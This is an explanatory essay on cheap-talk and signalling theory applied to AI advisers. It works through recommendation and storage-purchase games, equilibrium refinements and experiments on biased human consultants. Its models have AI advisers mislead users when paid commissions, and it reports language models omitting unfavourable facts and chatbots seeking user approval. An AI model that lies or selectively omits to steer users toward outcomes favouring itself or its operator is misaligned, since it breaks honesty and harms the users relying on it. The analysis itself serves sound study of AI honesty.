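# When an AI's advice can be believed without checking it: cheap talk, costly signals and the cost of lying

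## What it means to believe advice that cannot be checked

In game theory, cheap talk is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", in the words of Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987). Most everyday advice fits that description. A mechanic tells a driver that the brakes need replacing, or a chatbot tells a customer which of two insurance policies suits her, and the listener has to decide before finding out whether the speaker was right. Often the speaker also gains more from one decision than from another. The theory of cheap talk, which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel put into its standard form in 1982, describes when a rational listener should still believe such a speaker.

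Even when lying carries no direct penalty, a speaker can have a reason to tell the truth, because listeners act on what they hear and a misinformed listener may do something that is bad for the speaker too. Whether that reason is enough to keep the speaker honest depends on what the speaker and the listener each gain from each possible decision. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two quick answers that economists used to give, that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when talk is free and that people who can talk will reach an efficient outcome.

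### The recommendation game

Suppose an AI knows which of two options, X or Y, is better for a user. The user knows only that each is equally likely to be better. She gets 1 from the better option, 0 from the worse one and 0.6 from taking neither. The AI gets 1 if she takes the better option, plus a commission g if she takes X, whether or not X is better. If she takes neither, the AI gets 0. The user knows all these payoffs, including g. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested a similar game on human subjects, but their expert earned money only from the sale, with no reward for a good match.

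| | User takes X | User takes Y | User takes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | AI 1 + g, user 1 | AI 0, user 0 | AI 0, user 0.6 |
| Y is better | AI g, user 0 | AI 1, user 1 | AI 0, user 0.6 |

The AI is the *sender* and the user is the *receiver*. The *state*, ω, is which option is better, the *message*, m, is what the AI says, and the *action*, a, is what the user then does. Game theorists call a sender's private knowledge its *type*, so this game has two types of sender, one that knows X is better and one that knows Y is.

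The AI's payoffs in the table describe which outcomes its behaviour favours, and don't imply that it enjoys commissions. That behaviour comes from its training and its operator's instructions. An operator that tells a shopping assistant to push the house brand has tried to set g above zero. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of recommender systems that optimise for engagement and sales assistants that optimise for purchases. The leaning need not be hostile or commercial. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models chatbots that seek the user's approval, and its main application is training by comparison of rival answers. The theory requires only that a sender's behaviour favour some outcomes over others. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) includes deer as senders because large antlers signal strength to potential mates, though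 deer presumably don't reason about this. With AI systems in particular, a model may not act on a payoff stated in its instructions, so the g that matters is the one its advice would reveal over many cases.

Without advice, X and Y are each worth 0.5 to the user on average. Walking away is worth 0.6, so she walks away. Advice can change her mind only if it raises her confidence in either X or Y to at least 0.6.

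The usual way to work out whether the AI will tell the truth is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or *equilibrium* for short. This is a strategy for each side, plus beliefs for the receiver, such that each side does its best given the other's strategy and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) wherever that rule applies. Suppose the AI names the better option and the user takes whatever it names. The user does best to follow the advice, because following it gives her 1 and walking away gives her 0.6. Suppose also that the commission, g, is 0.5. When X is better, the AI gets 1.5 if it tells the truth and 0 if it lies. When Y is better, it gets 1 if it tells the truth and 0.5 if it lies. It has no reason to lie in either state, so truthful advice is an equilibrium, and the user can rely on the advice without checking it, even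 though she knows about the commission.

Now let g be 2. When Y is better, the truth still brings the AI 1, but "take X" brings it 2 if the user complies. Truthful advice is no longer an equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general test. Write a\*(ω) for the action the receiver would choose if she knew the state, and u for the sender's payoff. Provided that the receiver has one best action in each state, full truthfulness is possible exactly when

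u(a\*(ω), ω) ≥ u(a\*(ω′), ω) for every pair of states ω and ω′.

In words, no type of sender would gain if the receiver mistook it for another type. In the recommendation game, this condition can fail only when Y is better and the AI might claim X. It holds in that case exactly when 1 ≥ g.

At g = 2, the user can do the same calculation as the AI. If the AI says "X" in both states, she learns nothing from hearing it, so her confidence stays at one half and she takes neither option. Game theorists call an equilibrium *pooling* when every type sends the same message, and *separating* when different types send different messages, so that the receiver learns the state. In a *babbling* equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, whether the sender repeats the same message or talks at random.

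Both sides lose by it. The user gets 0.6 where honest advice would have given her 1. The AI gets 0, where honest advice that the user believed would have brought it 3 when X is better and 1 when Y is better, an average of 2. So the AI suffers more from its own temptation than the user does. It cannot escape by promising to be honest, because the promise is one more free message and the user has the same reason to doubt it. (Babbling is not inevitable at g = 2. An AI that lies only part of the time can keep some credibility, and a large enough cost on the false statement itself would restore honesty.)

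Babbling is also an equilibrium at g = 0.5, and even at g = 0. If the user ignores everything the AI says, the AI loses nothing by talking at random, and if it talks at random, she is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin accept this logic but call the outcome absurd between people who share a language. In their example, a worker, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally prefers the job that suits her, she says which one that is and the employer believes her. She could equally say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that the employer knew the code. But it makes no sense for the employer to treat plain English as noise when Sally has no motive to deceive. In a second version, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so her claim to high ability gives the employer no information. With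 low ability she gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the other, the same payoffs the AI faces at g = 2 when Y is better.

They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A message is *credible* when it rationally changes the receiver's belief, given what each type of sender gains by sending it. At g = 0.5, an AI that knew Y was better would gain nothing by saying "X", so the user can believe "X". At g = 2, that AI would gain by saying "X", so the user no longer has this reason to believe it.

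### What else a sender might be able to do

So far the AI can only talk. Three other abilities would change its position, and they work in rather different ways.

An AI might be able to send a *costly signal*, a message or act whose cost or benefit differs between types of sender, so that some types will not imitate it. Under a warranty, for example, the AI's operator has to compensate the user whenever a recommended option turns out to be the worse one, so recommending the worse option costs the operator more than recommending the better one. Costly signals are wasteful in the standard models that Sobel surveys, where every type except the lowest spends more on signalling than it would if the receiver already knew its type.

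The AI might hold *verifiable evidence*, which it can withhold but cannot fake. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove by playing that she is at least that good but cannot prove that she is no better, since the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. In the recommendation game, the useful evidence is proof that X is better. Suppose the user takes X when she sees that proof and Y when she does not. If X is better, the AI shows the proof and gets 3. If Y is better, it has no proof to show, so the user takes Y and the AI gets 1. The user gets the better option every time, even at g = 2, without any proof about Y. This result depends on her taking silence as a sign that X is worse, and there is some evidence that language models give a receiver reason to be suspicious of silence. *Verification Required* compared different credibility rules in persuasion games between two models.

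 Under a disclosure rule, *Verification Required* (2026) reports, the sending model largely stopped fabricating and turned to omission, revealing only the favourable attributes.

Finally, the AI might be capable of *commitment*, meaning that it or its operator fixes a reporting rule before the state is known, and the user knows the rule. Economists study this case under the name Bayesian persuasion. Commitment makes messages credible but not necessarily honest. At g = 2, the AI would average 2 by committing to tell the truth, but it averages about 2.33 by committing to say "X" whenever X is better and also in two-thirds of the cases where Y is better. When the user hears "X", she puts the chance that X is better at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6, just enough for her to follow the advice. She averages about 0.67, hardly more than she gets by walking away.

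*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) combines cheap talk, verifiable evidence and commitment in one model. The sender announces a reporting rule in advance. With probability ρ the message comes from that rule, and otherwise it comes from a rule that the sender picks privately after learning the state. The model reduces to cheap talk when ρ = 0 and the sender can misreport, and to Bayesian persuasion when ρ = 1. The theory predicts that at ρ = 1 senders convey the same amount of information whether they can misreport or only withhold. In the laboratory experiment, senders who could only withhold conveyed more. The researchers favour the explanation that some people behave as if they could not commit even when they can. If so, verifiable evidence helps communication more in practice than the theory predicts.

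### Why a language model's advice starts out as cheap talk

A language model can say "take X" as easily as "take Y" in either state, and neither sentence binds it afterwards. By assumption, the user cannot verify the answer before she acts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat model advice as cheap talk because the model speaks after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a reporting rule that outsiders have verified. That seems right, but the claim about commitment needs an argument, because the model's weights are fixed before it sees her question and its reporting rule might seem to be fixed with them. The user cannot reason from a fixed rule she does not know, and an operator can change the rule overnight with a new instruction. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies models that talk to one another, also takes costless, non-binding messages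 as its setting.

This is only a default. An operator can offer a warranty or attach documents that the user can inspect, and training might give a model a disposition against false statements that works like a cost of lying.

### Checking the advice and checking the adviser

Checking a piece of advice means finding out something about ω, for example by reading both insurance policies or getting a test result. Checking the adviser means finding out what produces its messages, such as its payoffs, its reporting rule or its past record. Sobel mentions the framed degree on a doctor's wall, from which a patient can learn something about the doctor's qualifications. The degree does not prove that she is a good doctor, and it gives no information about whether today's diagnosis is correct.

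Checking the adviser can still be enough for the user. If she learns that g is 0.5, she can act on "X" with full confidence while knowing nothing about X. In an experiment, Chung and Harbaugh found that biased experts lied more when the decision maker was unsure whether they were biased. This uncertainty also led unbiased experts to distort their advice. They tended to recommend against the option a biased expert would favor, because doing so looked less suspicious.

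An AI can also be tested by putting the same model through many cases where the tester already knows the answer. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this with 200 known states for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and compared every message with the truth. A user who cannot check her own case can still learn from such a test how the AI's messages relate to the true states, but she cannot be sure that the AI will behave the same way when it advises her. Suppose that the tests show perfect honesty, that the tested behaviour governs any given answer with probability ρ, and that otherwise the AI, with g = 2, says "X" whichever option is better. It then says "X" whenever X is better and in a share 1 − ρ of the cases where Y is better, so "X" is correct with probability 1/(2 − ρ). This probability reaches 0.6 at ρ = 1/3, and from that point on the user can reasonably follow the advice.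 However, she averages only about 0.67 at ρ = 1/3, and ρ must reach 0.9 for her to average 0.95.

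## How much an adviser with a known bias can say

In the recommendation game, a small commission does no harm, because the AI can only lie by sending the user to the wrong option, which is a big lie. Many questions leave room for smaller lies. Suppose a firm asks a storage company's AI how much cloud storage to buy, and the AI knows how much the firm will need. If the AI leans towards larger plans, it can recommend a few terabytes more than that.

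Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey when only the interests it shares with the receiver keep it honest. If the two have identical interests, as Wolitzky notes, a fully truthful equilibrium exists. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. Thomas Schelling had already drawn that contrast in 1960. Crawford and Sobel dealt with the cases in between, where the adviser and the receiver agree on much but not everything.

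In their leading example, the state ω is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here ω is the firm's true need, measured in units of 100 terabytes. The firm reads the AI's message and buys an amount a. Its loss is (a − ω)², so it does best to buy exactly what it needs. The AI's loss is (a − ω − b)², so the AI does best when the firm buys b more than it needs. Both sides know b. If b = 0.04, that excess is 4 terabytes.

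The AI's loss also grows if the firm buys far too much, so the two sides share an interest in avoiding that. If the AI's payoff rose with every terabyte sold, no information could pass between them in a game of this kind, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) point out in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*.

### Why the AI cannot just report the number

Suppose the firm believes whatever number the AI reports. An AI that knows ω = 0.30 would then say "0.34", and the firm would buy the amount that suits the AI best. The firm knows about the bias, so it might subtract 0.04 from whatever it hears. But then the AI would gain by saying "0.38".

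If the firm could work out ω exactly from the AI's messages, whatever code they used, an AI in state ω would send the message for state ω + b and get its ideal outcome. (Near the top of the scale, where ω + b is above 1, it would send the message for 1.) So full truthfulness is not an equilibrium for any positive bias b, however small.

The argument requires a nearby state that the adviser can imitate. Chen and colleagues give an example with only three possible states, 0, 1/2 and 1. Full truthfulness is an equilibrium in this example for any bias b below 1/4, because even the smallest exaggeration makes the receiver overshoot by half the scale.

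With a continuous state, the messages have to be vague, and the AI's bias b sets a minimum for how vague. For any two different amounts that the firm might buy in equilibrium, there is a state t at which the AI is indifferent between them. The AI's ideal amount in that state, t + b, must lie halfway between the two. The firm buys the smaller amount only after messages that come from states below t, so the smaller amount is at most t. It is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and the two amounts are at least 2b apart. At b = 0.04, the amounts that the firm might buy are at least 8 terabytes apart.

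### Vague messages that the firm can believe

Now suppose the AI names only an interval that contains ω. The firm knows where the cuts between intervals lie. To the firm, every state in the named interval is equally likely, so it buys the midpoint.

The AI will name the right interval as long as it is indifferent, at each cut, between the interval below and the interval above. Just above the cut it then prefers the higher interval, and just below it prefers the lower one. Take a cut at t, and let r be the next cut below it and s the next cut above (or the end of the scale). The firm buys (r + t)/2 if it hears the lower interval and (t + s)/2 if it hears the higher one. An AI in state t is indifferent when its ideal amount is halfway between them:

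t + b = (r + 2t + s)/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

s − t = (t − r) + 4b.

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If two neighbouring intervals had the same length and the truth lay at the cut between them, both midpoints would be equally far from the truth, and the AI's upward bias would make it prefer the higher one. The higher interval has to be longer so that claiming it falsely would push the firm further than the AI wants.

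This also fixes how many intervals there can be. If there are N of them and the first has length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1. Adding them gives NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or

L = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

The first interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals require b < 1/4, three require b < 1/12 and four require b < 1/24. If b is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. For small b, the largest possible N is close to 1/√(2b), so the bias has to fall to a quarter of its size before the AI can use twice as many messages.

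### The example at b = 0.04

At most four intervals fit, because 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96 is less than 1, while 2 × 0.04 × 5 × 4 = 1.6 is not. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before.

| The AI says that ω is | Length of interval | The firm buys |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| between 0.01 and 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
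| between 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| between 0.51 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

If an AI knows that ω is exactly 0.18, its ideal amount is 0.22. The firm buys 0.095 if the AI names the second interval and 0.345 if it names the third. Both amounts are 0.125 away from the AI's ideal, so it has no reason to prefer either. At ω = 0.17, its ideal amount is 0.21, which is 0.115 from the lower amount and 0.135 from the higher one, so it names the second interval, which contains ω.

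The advice gets less precise as the need gets larger, because an AI that gains from larger purchases has little reason to understate the need. When the AI says the firm needs almost nothing, it is accurate to within a terabyte, but "a lot" can mean anything from 51 to 100 terabytes.

Within an interval of length L, the firm's average squared error is L²/12, and ω falls in that interval with probability L. The expected loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over the four intervals, or 0.0132. A firm that ignored the AI would buy 0.5 every time and lose 0.0833 on average. So four vague messages from an adviser with a known bias remove about 84 per cent of the loss from not knowing ω.

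The vagueness hurts the AI too. The firm always buys the midpoint, so its errors average out to zero and the AI's bias doesn't raise the average purchase. The AI's expected loss is the firm's loss plus b², or 0.0148. If it could tell the exact truth and be believed, it would lose only b², or 0.0016. As in the recommendation game at g = 2, the sender would be better off if it weren't tempted to mislead.

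In experiments, human subjects and language models both tend to reveal more than this equilibrium allows, so these figures are better read as the amount of communication self-interest alone can support than as a forecast of behaviour. They are also not an upper limit on every kind of communication. *Noisy talk*, a paper by economists at Pittsburgh and Edinburgh, adds a chance of error to the channel between sender and receiver. With the same uniform state and quadratic losses, a small enough chance of error can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias.

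### Do closer interests mean better advice?

In this example they do, provided the two sides always use as many intervals as the bias permits. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tabulate the results for several values of b. At b = 0.12 there are two intervals and the firm's expected loss is 0.0352. At b = 0.08 there are three and the loss is 0.0263. At b = 0.01 there are seven and the loss is 0.0033.

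The general result assumes that each side has a single best action in every state, with payoffs that fall off smoothly and ever more steeply on either side of it. It also assumes that higher states call for higher actions on both sides, and that the sender's ideal action is always above the receiver's. Under these assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium amounts to a division of the states into intervals, that the number of intervals has a maximum, and that an equilibrium exists for every number up to that maximum. A correction to the existence proof appeared in 2021. It doesn't affect the storage example, because the formula for L constructs each equilibrium directly. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) still states the general result in its original form.

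To compare equilibria, Crawford and Sobel needed one more assumption, which Chen and colleagues call condition (M), for monotonicity. Once the first cut above the bottom of the scale is chosen, the indifference rule determines the cuts above it. Condition (M) holds if raising the first cut always raises all the later ones. In the storage example, the rule puts the j-th cut at j times the first cut plus 2bj(j − 1), so the condition holds. When it does, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals, and before either side knows the state, both expect to do better in an equilibrium with more intervals. Without the condition, two equilibria might have the same number of intervals, and counting intervals would not show which is better.

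Even when the condition holds, an equilibrium with more intervals doesn't give the receiver finer information about every state. At b = 0.04 there is also an equilibrium with two intervals and a cut at 0.42. In that equilibrium the firm can tell a need of 0.40 from a need of 0.45, which it can't do in the equilibrium with four intervals because both needs lead to the same message.

Crawford and Sobel's conclusion that advisers can convey more when their interests are closer to the listener's also assumes that the two sides coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. If they do not, an adviser with a bias of b = 0.01 might convey nothing while one with b = 0.12 conveys something.

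### The trouble with having several equilibria

Babbling is an equilibrium at every b, as it is in the recommendation game. At b = 0.04 there are three more equilibria, including the one worked out above.

| Number of intervals | Cuts | Firm's expected loss | Firm buys after the lowest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.0833 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.087 |
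| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.005 |

The practical difference for the firm is mostly between the first row and the second, since going from three intervals to four is worth almost nothing to it. Babbling is much worse than any of the other outcomes, but the payoffs alone do not determine whether a given AI and firm will end up there. The main objection to the claim that shared interests make talk credible is therefore that they only make credible talk possible, and people who share interests could still ignore one another.

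Part of the difficulty is that words have no meaning of their own in the model. As with Sally's "swordfish" and "sauerkraut", any words will do if the listener knows the code, so countless equilibria differ only in vocabulary. Those differences would be harmless by themselves, but the rows of the table differ in what the firm buys in each state.

Game theorists have standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria, and most of them depend on what a receiver should infer from an unexpected message. Those methods fail here because there may be no unexpected messages. The choice of message doesn't directly affect the AI's payoff, so a babbling AI can pick its numbers at random and eventually use every one of them.

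Before the AI learns ω, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Chen and colleagues do not find this a compelling reason to think they would agree on it, because the AI already knows ω when it speaks and may then prefer to have its advice ignored. If ω is 0.46, for example, the AI's ideal amount is 0.5. The firm buys that amount under babbling, but would buy only 0.345 in the equilibrium with four intervals.

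### Farrell's new words

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, applied the point about shared language to messages that are never sent in equilibrium, which he called neologisms. The firm still understands such a message and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell assumed that an unused message is always available, and he proposed a test for when it deserves belief. Under this test, the firm should believe the message "ω is in this set" if being believed and acted on would leave the AI better off than in the equilibrium in every state in the set and in no other state. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism could upset it.

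Babbling at b = 0.04 fails the test. Suppose the firm expects noise and buys 0.5 whatever it hears, and the AI then says, "You need less than 0.28." If the firm believed this, it would buy 0.14. In state 0.28, the AI's ideal amount is 0.32, which is 0.18 away from both 0.14 and 0.5, so the AI is indifferent between them. It prefers 0.14 in every lower state and 0.5 in every higher one. The AI therefore wants the firm to believe the sentence exactly when it is true, which gives the firm good reason to believe it.

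The test also rejects the equilibrium with four intervals. There, an AI in the top interval gets the firm to buy 0.755. Suppose it says instead, "You need more than 0.783." If the firm believed this, it would buy about 0.892. An AI in state 0.783 is indifferent between the two amounts, one in a higher state gains, and one in a lower state does not. An AI can make a similar claim in the top interval of every equilibrium in the table, so the test rejects them all. Chen and colleagues report that no equilibrium in the uniform-quadratic example is neologism-proof when more than one exists.

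This looks more like a fault in Farrell's criterion than a discovery about communication, because the criterion compares each equilibrium with a situation that could not last. The sentence about 0.783 is credible only if the firm keeps responding to the old messages as before. Once AIs in the highest states use the new sentence regularly, the old top message comes only from states between 0.51 and 0.783. The firm should then buy less in response to that message, which gives an AI just below 0.783 a reason to use the new sentence too.

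Related criteria do no better on this example. According to Chen and colleagues, announcement-proofness also rejects every equilibrium, and a criterion that the economist Matthew Rabin proposed in 1990 rejects none. The underlying idea has some empirical support. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and that senders departed from an equilibrium in ways that the credibility of the neologism predicted.

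### No incentive to separate

Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a weaker test that applies only to the lowest state. An equilibrium satisfies *no incentive to separate*, or NITS, if a sender in the lowest state does at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew the state.

In the storage example, suppose the AI knows that the firm needs no storage. The AI's ideal amount is 0.04. If the firm knew the truth it would buy 0, which misses that ideal by 0.04. Under babbling the firm buys 0.5, and with two intervals it buys 0.21, so in both cases the AI would rather reveal the truth. With three intervals the firm buys 0.087, which misses the ideal by 0.047, so the AI would still rather reveal the truth, but only slightly. With four it buys 0.005, which misses by 0.035, so the AI would rather not reveal it. Only the equilibrium with four intervals passes the test.

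In general, an equilibrium with N intervals fails the test exactly when one with N + 1 intervals also exists. It fails when the lowest AI wants to reveal itself, which happens when the midpoint of the first interval, L/2, is more than 2b, or L > 4b. Substituting the formula for L and simplifying gives 2bN(N + 1) < 1, which is the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for every game that satisfies condition (M). In other games, at least one equilibrium always passes, and several may.

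The preferences of an AI in the lowest state matter so much because the firm worries about exaggeration, and "You need nothing" is the one claim that cannot be an exaggeration. An AI with an upward bias would not normally gain by making that claim falsely. It gains only in an equilibrium where low states share a message with so many higher ones that the resulting purchase is too large even for a biased AI, as under babbling.

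Chen and colleagues back up this intuition by changing the game slightly. In one variation, the AI can prove that the need is no greater than it really is, but cannot prove that it is no smaller. An AI in the lowest state would use such a proof to break up any equilibrium that fails NITS, while those that pass would survive. (The opposite kind of proof, that the need is at least as great as claimed, would change everything. An AI in the highest state would show its proof, then one in the next highest, and so on down until the firm knew every state.)

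In another variation, there is a small chance that the AI always tells the truth and a small chance that the firm is credulous and takes every message at face value. A third adds a small lying cost k to the AI's payoff. As these chances or costs shrink towards zero, the equilibria of the altered game approach only those equilibria of the original game that satisfy NITS. These changes can therefore rule out babbling even when they are too small to affect the payoffs noticeably.

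The proofs assume that an AI in a higher state never sends a lower message, and the lying-cost version also assumes that the firm never buys less after hearing a higher message. The variation with honest senders and credulous receivers needs some such restriction. Without one, if losses are quadratic and there are finitely many states, messages and actions, any equilibrium of the original game can be approached by equilibria in which the AI sometimes sends a lower message in a higher state. For lying costs, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without the restriction.

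Gordon and colleagues later built an argument on that assumption. They suppose that messages have an order that both sides recognise, as numbers do, and that neither side ever goes against it. Each side then learns by responding to what the other did last. With b = 0.05 and three messages, low, middle and high, learning can start from babbling, where the AI always says "middle". Given the order, the firm must read an unexpected "low" as coming from ω = 0 and an unexpected "high" as coming from ω = 1, so it would buy 0, 0.5 or 1 after the three messages. The AI's best reply is now to say "low" below 0.20 and "high" above 0.70. The firm adjusts its purchases to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.85, and the AI moves its cuts to 0.225 and 0.60. As this continues, the cuts settle at about 0.133 and 0.467, which is the equilibrium with three intervals, the most that this bias allows. Learning reaches the same equilibrium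 from any other starting point, and so does a separate argument that repeatedly removes inferior strategies.

If there are more messages than the AI needs, only the highest ones remain in use after this process. With ten numbers available and b = 0.05, the AI would end up saying "8", "9" or "10", and the firm would know that "8" means very little storage. The language is inflated, but it doesn't mislead anyone who is used to it.

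The assumption of a shared order is easy to accept for an AI that answers in numbers or ordinary English, and it seems a better reason to expect informative advice than the fact that both sides would benefit. The learning argument also requires the firm, or others like it, to meet the same kind of adviser often enough to adjust. All of these arguments only select among the equilibria that a given bias allows. If the AI leans towards 25 terabytes too many on a scale of 100, then b is 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and no amount of experience with the AI will make its number informative.

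## Why a strongly biased adviser can still be believed

In the storage example, the AI has only one thing to exaggerate, and if its bias is large enough, its advice is worthless. When users are choosing between options, an adviser that praises X gives up the chance to praise Y. If users distrust praise of X, the adviser is more likely to make a sale by praising Y. A strongly biased adviser can therefore still convey some information, and on some points its word can be completely reliable.

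### The recommendation game at g = 2

At this commission, full honesty is not an equilibrium, and under babbling the user gets 0.6. In another equilibrium, the AI lies some of the time. When X is better, it says "X". When Y is better, it says "X" two times in three and "Y" otherwise. The user always follows "Y", but she follows "X" only half the time and otherwise takes neither option.

This is also the reporting rule the AI would choose if it could commit to one. The user hears "X" in five cases out of six, and her confidence that it is true is again 0.6. Following "X" is then worth as much to her as walking away, so she loses nothing by following it half the time. "Y" is always true, so following it gives her a payoff of 1.

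The AI's side depends on what each message brings it, given how the user responds.

| | AI says "X" | AI says "Y" |
|---|---|---|
| X is better | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Y is better | ½ × 2 = 1 | 1 |

When Y is better, both messages give the AI a payoff of 1, so it is willing to lie two times in three. When X is better, it strictly prefers to say "X".

The user's expected payoff is 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1, or about 0.67. Her whole gain over walking away comes from the one case in six in which the AI recommends Y. She can believe that advice completely because it goes against the AI's known interest. An AI that knew X was better would give up 1.5 by saying "Y" and gain nothing. She has to discount "X" because both types of AI would like her to believe it.

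A larger commission does not make the AI lie more often. For any g above 1, the AI lies just often enough to bring her confidence in "X" down to 0.6, and she follows "X" with probability 1/g. At g = 10 she follows it one time in ten and still averages 0.67. In an early version of their paper, Chung and Harbaugh likewise point out that when the alternative has a fixed value, the rate of lying depends only on the decision maker's preferences and the rate of acceptance only on the expert's payoffs. The AI's average payoff is 1 + 1/(2g), so it does slightly worse as its commission grows.

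This result depends on the user having a decent alternative to X and Y. If walking away were worth less than 0.5, she would take X or Y whatever she heard. An AI with g = 2 would then want her to take X in both states, so babbling would be the only equilibrium.

The equilibrium is also inefficient. After hearing "X", the user is indifferent about whether to follow it, so she would lose nothing by following it every time, and the AI would gain. But if she did, the AI would say "X" in every case. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves more generally that, leaving aside exceptional payoffs, any cheap-talk outcome in which one side randomises is inefficient.

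An AI has no reason to prefer lying exactly two times in three to lying at any other rate, but that rate can arise without anyone choosing at random. If some advisers mind lying more than others, those who mind least can lie every time and the rest never, and the user sees only the overall share of lies. Similarly, if users' alternatives differ in value, users with poor alternatives will follow "X" and those with good ones will take them instead.

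### A laboratory test

Chung and Harbaugh built both kinds of variation into their experiment. They recruited 80 business students at Indiana University and ran four sessions, each with ten "consultants" and ten "clients". The consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was better and recommended one. The client also had a private alternative, with a value drawn at random between $0 and $10. If the client chose it, the consultant earned nothing. Each treatment lasted ten rounds with a new partner every time, and the figures below come from the last five. (A fourth treatment, in which clients did not know whether the consultant was biased, is left out here.)

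| | Consultant's pay for A / B | Client's gain if A / B is the better one | False "A" | False "B" | "A" accepted | "B" accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | $8 / $8 | $10 / $10 | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| More pay for A | $10 / $5 | $10 / $10 | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| A worth more to client | $8 / $8 | $10 / $5 | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When the consultant is paid the same for either project, clients who hear no advice should take one of the two half the time. Clients who heard advice took one 79 per cent of the time, so a free and unverifiable recommendation helped the consultant sell.

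In the second row, purely self-interested consultants would recommend A every time. A client accepts a recommendation when her confidence in it exceeds the value of her alternative. If a share λ of consultants lie when B is better, her confidence in "A" is 1/(1 + λ), so claiming A earns a consultant $10/(1 + λ) on average, against $5 for an honest "B". Lying therefore pays more unless every consultant lies (λ = 1), when the two pay the same. Only 41 per cent lied, so a recommendation for A was still informative. Clients accepted 77 per cent of recommendations for B, which went against the consultant's interest, and 45 per cent of those for A. They were too suspicious of A, since at the actual rates of lying they should have accepted 68 per cent of those recommendations.

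The third row shows that equal pay doesn't guarantee honest advice. The consultant earned the same from either project, but clients were known to gain more from a good A than from a good B, so it was easier to persuade them to choose A. Chung and Harbaugh use the term "pandering" for recommending A for this reason.

Because subjects learned from one another, the researchers counted each session as a single observation. With four sessions, the lowest possible p-value in their rank test is 1/16. In all four, the differences in lying went in the predicted direction, and clients accepted "A" less often when it paid the consultant more. The test is small, and every subject met the treatments in the same order, so some of the lying may reflect practice. Even so, the advice clearly helped clients, who earned $27.42 on average. They would have earned about $20 by ignoring the consultants, and $37.50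 if the consultants had been honest and clients had responded in the best way.

### Comparisons across several questions

When there are only two options and one must be better, every recommendation is a comparison. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that comparisons can stay credible in much more complex settings, even when the adviser always wants the receiver to think more highly of everything.

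Their first example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The network gains from making either look serious, but it gains four times as much from the first, perhaps for partisan reasons. Its payoff is therefore 4 times the audience's estimate of the first scandal's seriousness plus the audience's estimate of the second's. The audience learns nothing from a claim that both are very serious, since the network would make it however serious they were.

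The network can still credibly say which scandal is the bigger story if the audience allows for its bias. Suppose the network names the second scandal whenever its seriousness is more than 0.36 times that of the first, with both measured from the midpoint of 0.5. The audience's estimates are then the average seriousness of each scandal, given which one the network named.

| The network plays up | Estimate for the first | Estimate for the second | Network's payoff |
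|---|---|---|---|
| the first scandal | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| the second scandal | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The network does equally well with either message, so it has no reason to lie. Playing up its favourite story raises the audience's estimate of that story by only 0.06 and lowers their estimate of the other by 0.24.

The number 0.36 is specific to this example, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some such dividing line always exists. Their argument starts with a line through the middle of the square of possible states, where the network reports which side the truth is on. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two sides, so if the network preferred to report one side at the start, it prefers the other at the end. At some angle in between, it must be indifferent. The argument works for two or more questions and any continuous payoff, however lopsided, as long as the payoff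 depends only on the receiver's estimates and the receiver knows the payoff.

An adviser can also reveal more by dividing each side again. When its payoff is a weighted sum, as here, it can reveal almost everything except the sum itself. The audience can learn a lot about how the two scandals compare, but not whether the weighted total is high or low, because the total is the one thing the network always wants to exaggerate.

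### Advisers who care only about the action

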